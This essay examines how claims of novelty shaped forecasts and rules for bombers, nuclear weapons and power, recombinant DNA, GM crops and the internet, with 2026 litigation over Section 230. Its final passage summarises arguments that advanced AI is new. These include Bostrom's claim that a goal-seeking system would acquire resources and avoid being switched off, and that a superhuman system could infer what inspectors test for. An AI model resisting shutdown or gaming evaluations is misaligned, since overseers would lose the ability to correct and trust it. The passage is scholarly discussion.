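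Lawrence Lessig, in *The Law of the Horse* (1999), agreed with Goldsmith that governments could regulate the internet but rejected Easterbrook's view that lawyers had nothing to learn from it. He listed four things that constrain behaviour: law, social norms, prices, and the way people have built the world, which online means computer code. A shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child. A website in 1999 could not, but only because engineers had designed the internet without a way to prove age, and they could add one. Governments could require such changes, and Lessig expected businesses to want many of them anyway because they needed to know who their customers were. If he was right, a forecast based on what the internet was like in 1996 would hold only until the code changed.

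### Governments and borders

In 2000 two French anti-racism groups sued Yahoo because people in France could view Nazi memorabilia on its American auction site, which was illegal under French law. Yahoo replied that it could not tell which visitors were French. The judge, Jean-Jacques Gomez, appointed three experts, including Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers. They estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70 percent of French users from their network addresses, and close to 90 percent if it also asked for their nationality. Yahoo was already showing French visitors advertisements in French. In November Gomez gave Yahoo three months to block French users from the Nazi auctions or pay 100,000 francs a day. Yahoo removed most Nazi items from its auctions in January 2001. It denied that the ruling was the reason and fought the order in American courts for years, but France could seize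 the property of its French subsidiary, so the removal fits Goldsmith's argument.

In March 2000 President Bill Clinton joked that controlling the internet in China would be like nailing Jell-O to a wall. The Chinese government filtered traffic where it entered the country and held domestic companies responsible for what their users wrote. More than a billion Chinese people now use a network that blocks Google, Facebook and most foreign news sites critical of the government.

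Democracies have also shown that they can enforce their laws on platforms, though they may use this power badly. A 2024 American law required the Chinese company ByteDance to give up control of TikTok in the United States or see the app banned. Techdirt, a technology policy blog that thought the alarm over TikTok absurd, reports that ByteDance still owns 19.9 percent of the restructured business.

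The prediction that states could not enforce their law online was therefore wrong as Barlow stated it. Johnson and Post were right about a narrower problem. Some companies apply the strictest country's rules everywhere because that is simpler, which gives foreign legislators influence over people who never elected them. Filters also let some blocked material through, and criminals who stay in uncooperative countries are hard to reach. But smugglers and pirate radio stations had posed similar problems before the internet, and those had not convinced people that borders were obsolete.

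### Growth without lasting competition

The government told the court in *Reno* that some 40 million people might be using the internet and that the number should reach 200 million by 1999. Later estimates put the number at about 250 million or more by the end of that year, so the government was right about the growth and, if anything, underestimated it.

Whether light regulation caused the growth is harder to say. Most of the largest platforms that publish users' posts began in the United States, and early lawsuits could easily have bankrupted some of them. But the United States also had a large domestic market, plenty of venture capital and leading computer scientists, and China's internet grew enormously under heavy regulation. Copyright is a closer comparison, because Section 230 does not cover it. Since 1998, American services have had to remove infringing copies after a proper complaint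 to keep their protection from damages. YouTube had a serious copyright problem from the start and still became one of the most popular sites in the world. So growth probably required some protection from liability, but not protection as broad as the courts gave in Zeran's case. The copyright rule has also been abused by people who file false complaints to remove speech they dislike.

The third prediction, that competition would stay open, was the least accurate. Congress wrote Section 230 partly to preserve a "vibrant and competitive free market". In the trial court's decision in *Reno*, Judge Stewart Dalzell listed low barriers to entry as one of the internet's essential features and thought they created "a relative parity among speakers". Publishing is still cheap, but reaching an audience usually means going through one of a few companies. In 2024 a federal judge found that Google had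 illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, and in 2025 another found that it had monopolised parts of online advertising. The evidence on social media is less clear. Facebook displaced MySpace, and in November 2025 a third judge ruled that the government had not proved that Meta, Facebook's owner, still had a monopoly, because TikTok and YouTube competed with it. In June 2026 Senators Charles Grassley and Amy Klobuchar introduced another bill on platform competition, which the industry opposed, according to Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026).

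### The record of telephone and radio

The history of older networks gave reason to doubt this third prediction. After Alexander Graham Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent telephone companies started up in the United States, and by 1907 they had about half the country's telephones. But a telephone is more useful if it reaches more people. Bell's company, AT&T, owned the best long-distance lines and often refused to connect its rivals. It also bought many of them, and by the 1930s it controlled roughly four-fifths of American telephones.

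Radio began even more openly, with colleges, churches, shops and amateurs running stations in the early 1920s. In 1922 Herbert Hoover, then the secretary of commerce, said it was inconceivable to let such a medium drown in "advertising chatter". Within ten years NBC and CBS dominated national broadcasting, advertising paid for it, and most college stations had closed or changed hands. Parents' groups were soon complaining about the programmes' effects on children.

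Someone who took these cases as a reference class in 1996 would have correctly expected a few companies to dominate, advertising to pay for most services, and the competition for attention to lead to a fight about children. Tim Wu, a law professor, argued in *The Master Switch* (2010) that American information industries have repeatedly moved from open beginnings to closed control. He asked in the title of a 2011 essay, *Is Internet Exceptionalism Dead?*, whether the internet could still be considered different.

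Comparing the internet with radio and the telephone would also have misled in places. Scarce frequencies helped the radio networks, and as Stevens pointed out, the internet had no such scarcity. Neither older industry involved strangers publishing to one another in such volume, so their history would have offered little guidance on moderation. Two industries are also a small sample. Magaziner's framework used the differences to argue against the old regulations. But the old industries tended towards concentration less because of those regulations than because a large network is valuable, so that part of their history was still relevant to the internet.

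### Three waves of exceptionalism

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, uses the term internet exceptionalism for laws that treat online activity differently from the same activity elsewhere. In *The Third Wave of Internet Exceptionalism*, he divides these laws into three waves. In the first, during the mid-1990s, legislators hoped the internet would avoid the faults of older media and treated it more favourably than them. His main example is Section 230, under which a website can escape liability for words that would make a printed newspaper liable.

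In the second wave, from the later 1990s, lawmakers instead restricted some online activities more than their offline equivalents. In 2005 a Texas website called Live-shot offered customers remote-controlled hunting with a real gun on its game farm. The owner hoped to attract people who could not otherwise hunt, such as paraplegics, and an employee watched the gun and could override it. More than three dozen states banned internet hunting, and California also banned internet fishing. Goldman complains that nobody explained why internet hunting was worse than ordinary hunting, though a state senator had objected that it took no hunting skill. That objection would also rule out some hunting in person.

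In the third wave, legislators stopped treating the internet as one thing and wrote separate rules for blogs, virtual worlds and social networks, including proposals that sites such as MySpace verify their users' ages. Policy Options (2018) suggested that a fourth wave, "repudiation", might have begun when Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to explain the company's conduct to Congress.

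Goldman thinks special rules can be justified, but he asks legislators to say what is different about the internet and why the difference justifies the rule. The original purpose of Section 230 passes this test, because no earlier publisher had both received more material than it could read and wanted to remove some of it. The bans on internet hunting do not obviously pass. The test is harder to apply to the wider immunity that courts later built on Section 230, because Congress had not clearly asked for all of it.

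### Has Section 230 outlived its reasons?

Defenders of Section 230 say it made possible every service that depends on strangers' contributions, from Wikipedia to restaurant reviews. Jeff Kosseff called his 2019 history of its main provision *The Twenty-Six Words That Created the Internet*. Techdirt argues that the law's main benefit was getting bad lawsuits dismissed as early as possible. A small forum that would win after two years of litigation may still close or delete the disputed post because it cannot afford the legal fees. The First Amendment would protect many of the same posts, but usually later and at greater expense.

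Critics reply that Congress wrote the law for young companies that passed on messages, and that it now protects some of the world's richest companies, which choose what each user sees. They also point to people the law leaves without a remedy, such as Matthew Herrick, whose former boyfriend put fake profiles of him on the dating app Grindr. More than a thousand men came looking for Herrick at his home and workplace. He said he complained to Grindr dozens of times. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred most of his claims. Danielle Citron and Benjamin Wittes had proposed in 2017 that services keep their immunity only if they take reasonable steps against unlawful uses they know about, which would restore something like the bookseller's duty.

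Both assessments can be right, because they mostly concern different companies and different conduct. Reading every post is still difficult, and for a volunteer-run forum the problem is as serious as it was for Prodigy. But that difficulty does little to justify immunity for a company that ignores repeated warnings about one dangerous account, or for the design of features that a company controls completely. Narrower immunity also has risks. In 2018 Congress removed protection for sites that facilitate sex trafficking. Some lawful services then closed whole sections, and in the first three years federal prosecutors used the law's new criminal offence only once.

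### The courts return to older comparisons

The Supreme Court could have narrowed Section 230 in 2023, when it ruled on lawsuits by families of people killed in terrorist attacks. The families had sued Google and Twitter for hosting and recommending extremist material. KFI AM 640's *Supreme Court Rules Twitter, Google Not Liable For Extremist Content* (2023) reported that the Court left the scope of Section 230 unchanged. The justices decided instead that the companies had not knowingly helped the attackers, and compared their platforms to telephones and email, which terrorists also use.

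A year later, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the court considered laws in Florida and Texas that limited how large platforms could remove or rank posts. The states compared platforms to telephone companies, which must carry everyone's calls. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, compared choosing posts for a feed to a newspaper editor's choice of articles, which the First Amendment protects. The court sent both cases back without a final decision because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered, according to Techdirt's *In Content Moderation Cases, Supreme Court Says ‘Try Again’* (2024). In June 2026 a federal judge in Florida declined to decide the case there without a trial, although Techdirt reports that he called the law "literally impossible" to obey.

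The newspaper comparison helps platforms resist laws like these but may hurt them when someone sues. If a feed is the platform's own expression, it is harder to describe it as somebody else's speech. In August 2024, a federal appeals court relied on *Moody* for this point when it allowed a mother to sue TikTok for recommending a video of the "blackout challenge" to her ten-year-old daughter, who died after copying it. Other courts generally have not gone that far.

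In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court considered how far *Reno* still applied. Texas had required websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. The court upheld the law six to three. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, distinguished *Reno* without overruling it. He reasoned that the 1996 act had in effect banned speech between adults, while the Texas law only required adults to prove their age. He compared this to showing identification to buy alcohol, and relied on a 1968 case about a shop that sold sexual magazines to a minor. He also wrote that the internet had changed since the 1990s. In 1999 only about two in five American households had access at home, but by 2024 about 95 percent of teenagers had access to a smartphone. Kagan, dissenting, argued that *Reno* and later cases required a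 stricter test, though she thought the law might pass it.

Thomas's opinion supports Lessig's view of the debate better than Barlow's. In 1997 the justices had found that age checks were too expensive for most non-commercial sites and that users rarely came across sexual material by accident, but both findings depended on the software and business of the time. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor recognized this in her partial dissent in *Reno*, writing that technology might one day make adult zones possible online. The Texas law still gives adults a worry that showing a licence to a shop assistant does not, because a website can keep a record of who visited.

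### Verdicts, settlements and bills in 2026

Lawyers have found a way around Section 230 by suing over what platforms do themselves. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who became addicted to their platforms as a child. A New Mexico jury had found against Meta in another case the day before (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The Los Angeles damages were $6 million. Meta asked the judge to set the verdict aside under Section 230, arguing that the woman was addicted to other people's posts and not to the platform (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). The judge refused, and Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

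Meta's theory is partly right, since few people would scroll all night through boring posts. But a company can change its notifications, its time limits or the way one video follows another without reading a single post, so these features do not raise the problem that led Congress to protect Prodigy in 1996. That problem would return if juries applied the label "design" to material they dislike.

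On 10 August a federal appeals court in California weakened the other main benefit of the law. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, EFF lawyer Cope (2026) explains that a platform that loses its Section 230 argument at the start of a case must now usually go through the whole case before it can appeal. Cope warns that small services, unlike Meta, cannot afford this and will remove more speech to avoid being sued.

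Sixteen days later Meta agreed to pay about $17 billion, about eight percent of its 2025 revenue, to settle claims by 47 states that it had harmed young people's mental health. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) lists the changes the company accepted for children's accounts: a hard cap on daily use, no push notifications during school hours, stronger age checks, better parental controls and limits on features such as "like" counts.

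New Mexico won a larger sum in October, and its case depended even less on any theory about the internet. It relied on the much older rule that a company must not mislead its customers. The state accused Meta of lying to users about how it handled hate speech and misinformation and about who could see their data. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained information on as many as 87 million people. *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that jurors found 26 of 29 statements misleading and counted more than 43 million violations of the state's consumer protection law. At up to $5,000 each, the violations could have cost Meta more than $219 billion, but the judge reduced the penalty to $25 billion, or less than $600 per violation. Meta calls the case an attempt to "impose a tax on speech" and will appeal.

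Congress has moved more slowly. In June the House and Senate disagreed over whether to impose a "duty of care" on social media companies (Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026)). The phrase comes from ordinary negligence law, which normally requires people to take reasonable care not to injure others. The House had put a revised Kids Online Safety Act into a larger package, the KIDS Act. An article on Techdirt objected that the bill's combined requirements would push companies to check every user's age, including adults', though the bill's supporters deny that it requires this.

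In November senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced a bill that would let families sue technology companies even if the families had accepted terms of service requiring private arbitration, according to CBS News' *Hawley, Durbin introduce Roblox safety bill ahead of first-ever congressional hearing*. Mollenkamp (2026) reported on 17 November, in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, that senators also hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defence bill before the session ended.

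## Did setting analogies aside help or hurt foresight?

In all six cases, people set aside a comparison because they thought the technology was too new for it. The table lists those choices, the decisions that followed, and the direction of the main forecasting errors.

| Case | What people said was new | Was it new? | Comparison they set aside | Decision | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
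| Bomber | Air attack could end a war within days | Bombing distant cities was fairly new; nobody had won a war that way | Britain's own record of air defence and nationwide casualties in 1917–18 | Bombers, then fighters; evacuation and hospital beds; failed talks on abolition | Deaths and panic: too high. Homelessness: too low |
| Atomic bomb | Its power, and the failure of old ways to control weapons | The physics and power were new; governments' behaviour mostly was not | Poison gas; treaties backed by inspectors | State monopoly and secrecy; failed plan for international ownership | Length of the American monopoly: too long. Risk of early nuclear war: probably too high |
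| Civil nuclear power | A hazard with no record of losses | Yes, in 1957 | Other insured industries | Capped liability and a special regulator | Danger from small faults: too low. Time until insurers could cope: too short |
| Recombinant DNA | Genes crossing natural barriers between species | The method was new; the crossing was not | Natural gene transfer; much of medicine's experience with bacteria | A pause, then strict rules, later relaxed | Danger: too high |
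| Modified crops | In Europe, the way of altering organisms; American officials saw little new | The method was new; most of the risks were not | In Europe, ordinary breeding; at Monsanto, weeds' resistance to earlier herbicides | A special law in Europe; existing laws in America | Harm from food: too high. Resistant weeds: too low |
| Internet | A medium without borders, open to every speaker | The volume of posts was new; governments' hold on local companies was not | The telephone and radio industries | Immunity for platforms and light regulation | Lasting competition: too high. Governments' power: too low |

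Believing that a technology is new does not reliably make people either too frightened or too hopeful. People overestimated the danger from bombers and recombinant DNA and underestimated the danger from reactor faults and herbicide-resistant weeds, while the internet's supporters hoped for too much. But in three of the cases, a dramatic harm drew attention away from a less dramatic one. British planners worried about mass death from bombing and overlooked the people who would lose their homes. American regulators prepared for a burst pipe, but the accident that happened involved a stuck valve. The public argument over modified crops was largely about food, while resistant weeds were the more serious problem.

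### How analogies mislead

An analogy can influence people even when it is irrelevant to the problem. In *Seeing the past in the present*, Gilovich (1981) asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary players. They gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a professional in the same position. He then gave 42 political science students an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small neighbour. Some students read a version with incidental reminders of the Second World War, such as a briefing in "Winston Churchill Hall" and refugees fleeing in boxcars. In the other version, the hall was named after Dean Rusk, secretary of state during the Vietnam War, and the refugees fled in small boats. The students reminded of the Second World War leaned more towards intervention.

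The experiment was small and the crisis had no correct answer, so it can't show that the students would have given better advice without the reminders. Still, it shows that a comparison can affect a decision even when no one has argued for the comparison.

The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong looked for the same effect among officials in *Analogies at War* (1992), which uses interviews and declassified documents to study why the United States sent large forces to Vietnam in 1965. Khong argues that analogies helped officials privately define the problem, judge the stakes and estimate the chance of success, whereas sceptics suspect that leaders find a historical parallel only after choosing a policy. The Korean War mattered most. It gave officials reason to think intervention could succeed, but China had entered that war when American troops neared its border, which helps explain why President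 Lyndon Johnson escalated gradually.

Johnson also had Munich in mind. Khong (2021), in *Beware of Munich*, quotes a note Johnson wrote while deliberating: "To give in = another Munich." Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend, repeatedly told him that it was not another Munich. George Ball, the undersecretary of state, preferred a comparison with the French, who had lost to Vietnamese forces at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. In June 1965 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, sent Johnson a memorandum on whether the French defeat was a useful analogy. The memorandum focused on the differences, such as the weakness of French governments and the unpopularity of their war at home, and the officials rejected what was a good precedent.

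Historical analogies also persuade the public, and a politician can use a bad one as easily as a good one. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports three survey experiments with 4,444 Americans that described foreign policy decisions and varied how the president justified them. Citing a historical analogy raised the belief that the president had chosen the best strategy by an average of 7.4 percentage points compared with giving no analogy. Other reasoned justifications, such as experts' advice, worked about as well.

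### Whether analogies improve forecasts

None of these studies measured whether people who use analogies predict better. The most direct test is Green and Armstrong's *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), which their 2004 working paper describes in more detail. They wrote short descriptions of eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, and listed three to six possible outcomes for each. In one, nurses threatened to strike over pay, and in another, a country threatened to bomb its upstream neighbour's new dam.

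Some experts chose the outcome they expected. Others listed similar conflicts they knew of, rated each from 0 to 10 for similarity, and matched its result to one of the possible outcomes. For this second group, the researchers always took the forecast from the conflict the expert rated most similar. One expert considering a hostile takeover of a telephone company listed a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3), so the researchers used the outcome matched to the bank takeover.

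| Source of the forecast | Number of forecasts | Average share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgment | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 97 | 46% |
| Structured analogies, expert listed one | 53 | 38% |
| Structured analogies, expert listed two or more | 44 | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

A single analogy helped forecasters little. When researchers asked experts for analogies, those who could think of none were right 34 percent of the time, and those who listed one were right 38 percent of the time. People tend to stop looking for parallels when they find one that supports what they already think. Green and Armstrong give the example of American officials who approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, based on a comparison with Milford Haven in Wales. Critics pointed out that Milford Haven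 had not operated long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 a tanker ran aground there and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of oil.

Searching widely for analogies and then relying on the closest match seems to have helped more than combining them all. When the researchers tried four ways of combining them, accuracy fell to 39 or 40 percent. In 22 cases, an expert's personal forecast contradicted the analogies he or she had just listed. Those forecasts were right 25 percent of the time, while the closest match would have given the right answer 45 percent of the time. Experience did not help much, and more confident forecasts may have been less accurate. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* summarises a related study of unaided experts, in which 68 high-confidence forecasts were 28 percent accurate and 35 low-confidence ones were 41 percent accurate.

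I would be easy to make too much of these numbers.

Green and Armstrong tested only eight conflicts and did not assign experts to methods at random. Experts who can recall several cases may also differ from other experts in ways that matter. On the nurses' dispute, unaided judgment did better, at 73 percent against 57 percent. Even the improved method was wrong more than half the time. In an earlier test by other researchers, a similar procedure predicted sales from shop promotions no better than an experienced buyer. Takeovers and pay disputes are also common, so experts have far more cases to draw on than they would for a new weapon.

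Construction has even more past cases. Bent Flyvbjerg, the planning scholar who developed reference class forecasting, and his colleagues studied 258 transport projects and found that costs exceeded the forecast in about nine out of ten. The average overrun was about 45 percent for railways, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels and 20 percent for roads. In 2004 consultants used such records to check a plan for a tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated £320 million, including a reserve for surprises. The consultants estimated that the project would need a budget of £400 million to have an 80 percent chance of avoiding an overrun. The city later changed the scheme, and the line that opened in 2014 cost £776 million. Inflation and changes to the route make the figures hard to compare exactly, but the consultants' figure was closer to the final cost than the promoters' estimate and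 still much too low.

Using past cases also requires remembering them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes research in which people often failed to recall a useful earlier case that was still in their memory, and tended to recall cases that looked similar instead of ones that worked the same way. Other researchers later disputed these findings. If the findings are even partly right, an official's failure to think of a precedent for a new technology is weak evidence that none exists.

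### Two columns on a sheet of paper

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the presidential scholar Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May set out a method for officials who have to use history in a hurry. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato 2024) explains that officials begin by separating what they know about a situation from what is unclear and what they only presume. When somebody offers an analogy, officials list how it resembles the present case and how it differs. In May's practical version, described in the Belfer Center's *Applied History Manifesto*, an official writes the analogy at the top of a page, draws a line down the middle, puts similarities on one side and differences on the other, and consults a historian if there are fewer than three of either.

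Here is how the page might have looked for the comparison that Stimson rejected in September 1945, between the atomic bomb and poison gas.

| Similar | Different |
|---|---|
| Scientists in several countries understood the principle | One bomb could destroy most of a city |
| Many people found the weapon repugnant | Making it took uranium and enormous plants |
| A country that used it would invite retaliation once its enemies had it | In 1945 only one country had it |

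Which difference matters depends on the question. The bomb's power makes gas a poor guide to how many people a nuclear war would kill. Retaliation matters more for predicting whether governments would use the bomb, and the difference in the last row disappeared when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Someone listing these differences in 1945 could have seen that the comparison with gas would improve with time.

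Neustadt and May added other checks. They asked advisers to put odds on an outcome and say how much of their own money they would bet on it. They also recommended asking what new evidence would change a presumption. This is "Alexander's question", named after Russell Alexander, a public health professor who in 1976 put such a question to colleagues planning to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu.

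The method's main success story is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy and his advisers examined their analogies unusually carefully. They dropped comparisons with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade, but a comparison between a surprise air strike on Cuba and the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor helped turn Kennedy against the strike. The case is a weak test of foresight because the Pearl Harbor comparison was about morality, and because Neustadt and May chose the case knowing that it had ended well. Bundy's 1965 memorandum shows how the method can fail, since someone who wants to reject an analogy can always find three differences. Requiring three likenesses as well makes this harder, but the person who made the list still decides how much each item matters.

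### Mechanisms and behaviour

Considerable evidence supports the hypothesis that, in the six cases, claims about how a technology physically works held up better than claims about how people and states would behave. Bombers flew over armies to reach cities, but civilians did not panic in the way planners had expected. Nuclear fission was as powerful as physicists said, but governments kept dealing with weapons in fairly familiar ways. Web pages crossed borders, but governments still enforced their laws.

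This comparison is unfair to people who forecast behaviour, because many of the claims about mechanism were not forecasts. Truman did not have to predict that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. When scientists did make predictions about physics or biology, their record was mixed. The American consultants of 1946 were too hopeful about denaturing and too doubtful about fusion. Many biologists were wrong about natural barriers between species, and Monsanto's scientists were wrong about resistant weeds. The specialists who judged the laboratory strain of *E. coli* in 1977 did better, but they already had test results.

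Some forecasts of behaviour were also accurate. The predictions of a nuclear arms race came true, and they assumed only that governments would treat a powerful new weapon much as they had treated earlier ones. The worst forecasts of behaviour assumed that people would act in ways nobody had observed, such as whole cities collapsing in panic. The accuracy of a claim therefore seems to have depended less on whether it was about physics or behaviour than on whether anyone had tested it or had a record to check it against. One exception is Baruch's claim that terror had never stopped people from using weapons. He appealed to the whole history of weapons, but since 1945 terror has apparently helped to prevent the use of nuclear weapons.

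### Parts and wholes

Another hypothesis is that forecasters did better when they compared parts of a technology, rather than the whole, with earlier cases. The question of whether anyone could read every message on a busy online service had a useful answer, which justified a particular rule, while the broader question of whether the internet is like radio has none. The Franck Report's forecast about uranium did not depend on whether the atomic bomb was unprecedented, because it compared only the size of the Soviet Union with that of other countries that had ore. When companies put an insect toxin into maize, American regulators made good use of their long experience with insects becoming resistant to sprays.

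Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *We've Been Here Before*, recommend something similar for artificial intelligence. They compare it with nuclear secrecy, the biology of the 1970s and forensic technology because those cases raise problems at different scales, from national security to the health of a city to the rights of an individual. They use each comparison for a different part of the problem and pay attention to where it doesn't fit.

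The hypothesis fails where forecasters split a question into parts and then multiplied estimates that were too high. British planners expected more than four times the tonnage of bombs that fell on London and about three times as many casualties per ton, so their casualty forecast was more than twelve times too high. Even small errors can compound this way. A forecaster who multiplies ten quantities, each overestimated by 20 percent, will end up about six times too high (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2).

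Splitting a technology into parts can also hide how the parts interact. Rasmussen's team had records for valves and pumps, but much of the risk came from operators and from faults that several systems shared. The CIA's analysts and Kahneman's curriculum team both had plenty of detail and still forecast badly. Comparing parts helps when each part has its own record and somebody checks how the parts fit together. Otherwise, it only adds calculation to a forecast that still takes the inside view.

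### Rejecting one comparison or all of them

Forecasters may have done better when they rejected one bad analogy than when they rejected all of them, perhaps because rejecting all of them left very few data points. Justice Stevens gave specific reasons for rejecting radio as a model for the internet and then chose the telephone instead, which was more useful than declaring the medium wholly new. The British planners, by contrast, dismissed earlier wars and took their casualty rate from eighteen raids.

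The 2008 financial crisis, which is not one of the six cases, shows a similar contrast. Henry Paulson, the treasury secretary, called it more severe and unpredictable than any crisis in living memory. The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff had just collected 350 financial crises from eight centuries, and over a period that long, a crisis unprecedented in one lifetime can be fairly ordinary. According to the Belfer Center, they warned that American growth could be stunted for another five to seven years, when many others expected a quick recovery. The slow recovery that followed was much closer to their forecast.

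But few people in the six cases rejected every comparison. Douhet drew on sea power for his, and Stimson drew on his own experience of people. They replaced one analogy with another, and they had less reason to examine the new one because they believed they were no longer relying on the past.

A shortage of data was not always the problem either. British officials had better casualty figures than the one they used, and the timetable of a single completed bomb project predicted the Soviet timetable better than most experts did. Rejecting a single analogy also often did harm. The officials who dismissed the analogy to Dien Bien Phu later lost a war, and the consultants who dismissed treaties with inspectors underestimated the arrangement that governments eventually adopted. Monsanto's scientists kept a precedent, but it was too narrow.

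A weaker form of the hypothesis remains plausible, that forecasters do better when they examine several comparisons and give reasons for the one they use. The experiments on conflicts also suggest this. But several comparisons may still be too few to forecast from. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. How discouraging this is depends on how many such technologies there have been. If governments succeeded in restricting them one time in four, a set of five cases would still contain no success about 24 percent of the time (0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24), and a set of twenty would contain none about 0.3 percent of the time.

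### Good forecasts and good decisions

A forecast can be wrong and still support a sensible decision. A precaution is worth taking when its cost is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the damage it would prevent. For example, a £1 million measure that would prevent £100 million of damage is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above one percent. If the chance is five percent, the harm will usually not happen, and whoever took the precaution will usually look foolish. Britain's gas masks are a reasonable example. The gas attack they were meant for never came, but the German air force could have launched one, and the masks cost little compared with the value of the lives they could have saved.

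In 1976, a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. Krause (2006) recounts in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* that the 1918 pandemic was prominent in officials' minds, and that they began vaccinating the whole country against a pandemic that never came. More than 40 million people received the vaccine. The government stopped the programme that December after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that affected roughly one extra person for every 100,000 vaccinated.

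The failed forecast does not settle whether officials were wrong to act. Manufacturers needed months to make vaccine, so if officials had waited for certainty, they would have had none in time. But although production had to start early, vaccination could wait. Officials could have stored the vaccine until the virus appeared somewhere else, an option some advisers raised. Some of the scientists estimated the odds of an epidemic, but only as a favour to a colleague who was writing a paper, and the figures did not affect the decision.

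Accurate forecasts have also led to poor rules. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard foresaw that nuclear fission could produce a weapon and urged colleagues to stop publishing their results, and some journals held papers back. Aidinoff and Kaiser describe how the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed the missing papers, took this as confirming their suspicions, and pressed Soviet officials harder to take fission seriously. Congress was right in 1946 that other countries would want American atomic secrets, but its secrecy law cut off Britain after Soviet spies had already taken many of those secrets.

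The internet was the opposite case. Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, wrongly expected competition to last, but their narrower reason for the law, to let services moderate posts, did not depend on that forecast. The quality of a rule depends partly on how much harm it does if the forecast behind it is wrong. Berg and his colleagues could end their moratorium within months, so they needed much less confidence in their forecast than Congress would have needed for a permanent ban.

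### Six famous cases

Six cases cannot establish much about technology in general. If each case were a coin toss, at least five of the six would come out the same way about 22 percent of the time. The cases are also not independent. Planners reused schemes for controlling aircraft when they tried to control the atomic bomb, and Pollack had Hiroshima in mind when he worried about recombinant DNA. Hindsight also affects the table, because the comparison people should have kept is easier to identify once the outcome is known. In 1945 someone could have proposed dozens of precedents for the bomb, and most of them would have been useless.

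Nobody knows what would have happened under different decisions. If officials had believed a lower forecast, fewer Londoners might have died because the money would have gone to better shelters, or more might have died because officials would have evacuated fewer people. Comparisons between countries help a little, as with genetically modified food in North America and western Europe. But the early nuclear arms race affected the whole world, so there is no other outcome to compare it with.

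The most serious problem is that the famous cases are not a representative sample. Historians write about technologies that turned out to matter, which makes claims of novelty look more accurate than they were. Suppose people called a hundred inventions revolutionary and only ten changed very much. Someone who studied six of those ten would conclude that such claims usually contain some truth, when nine out of ten were exaggerated. Spectacular mistakes, such as the forecast of two million casualties, also become famous, which makes forecasters look worse than they were. There is no reason to expect the two distortions to cancel out.

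A fair sample would include inventions that people have largely forgotten or no longer find remarkable. In 1950 the Nobel-winning chemist Irving Langmuir said that weather control could be as powerful a weapon as the atomic bomb. Governments took the idea seriously enough to agree a treaty in 1977 against the hostile use of environmental modification, but nobody has learned to steer a hurricane. The polygraph, or "lie detector", is a less extreme example. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes how newspapers made it famous after John Larson, a police officer and physiology student in California, used it in a theft case in 1921. American courts soon refused to admit its results because scientists had not generally accepted the method. Employers had no such rule, and by 1983 Americans outside the federal government were taking more than a million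 tests a year for jobs.

The six cases can show how particular forecasts went wrong, but not how often claims of novelty are right. Estimating that would require a list of all the technologies that people called unprecedented in, say, 1950, drawn from documents written at the time, before anyone knew which inventions would succeed. The list would also show how often governments acted on such claims.

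## Advanced AI: who says it has no precedent, and what was decided on that ground

Advanced AI belongs on such a list because people are calling it unprecedented before anyone knows how it will turn out. There are four main positions on whether it is new. American officials, legislators and companies have made or proposed rules for it, only some of which depend on its being new.

### The case that AI is new in kind

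In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could design machines better than people can. It would design a better machine, which would then do the same. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided people could keep it under control. This process is called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Reactors and bacteria cannot do research, so they cannot improve their successors in this way.

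The second argument is that AI systems, unlike bombs, can pursue goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that a capable system pursuing almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it succeed. The third argument is that AI may exceed human ability in general, including the ability of the people supervising it. Unlike a nuclear reactor, an AI system might then work out what its inspectors are testing for.

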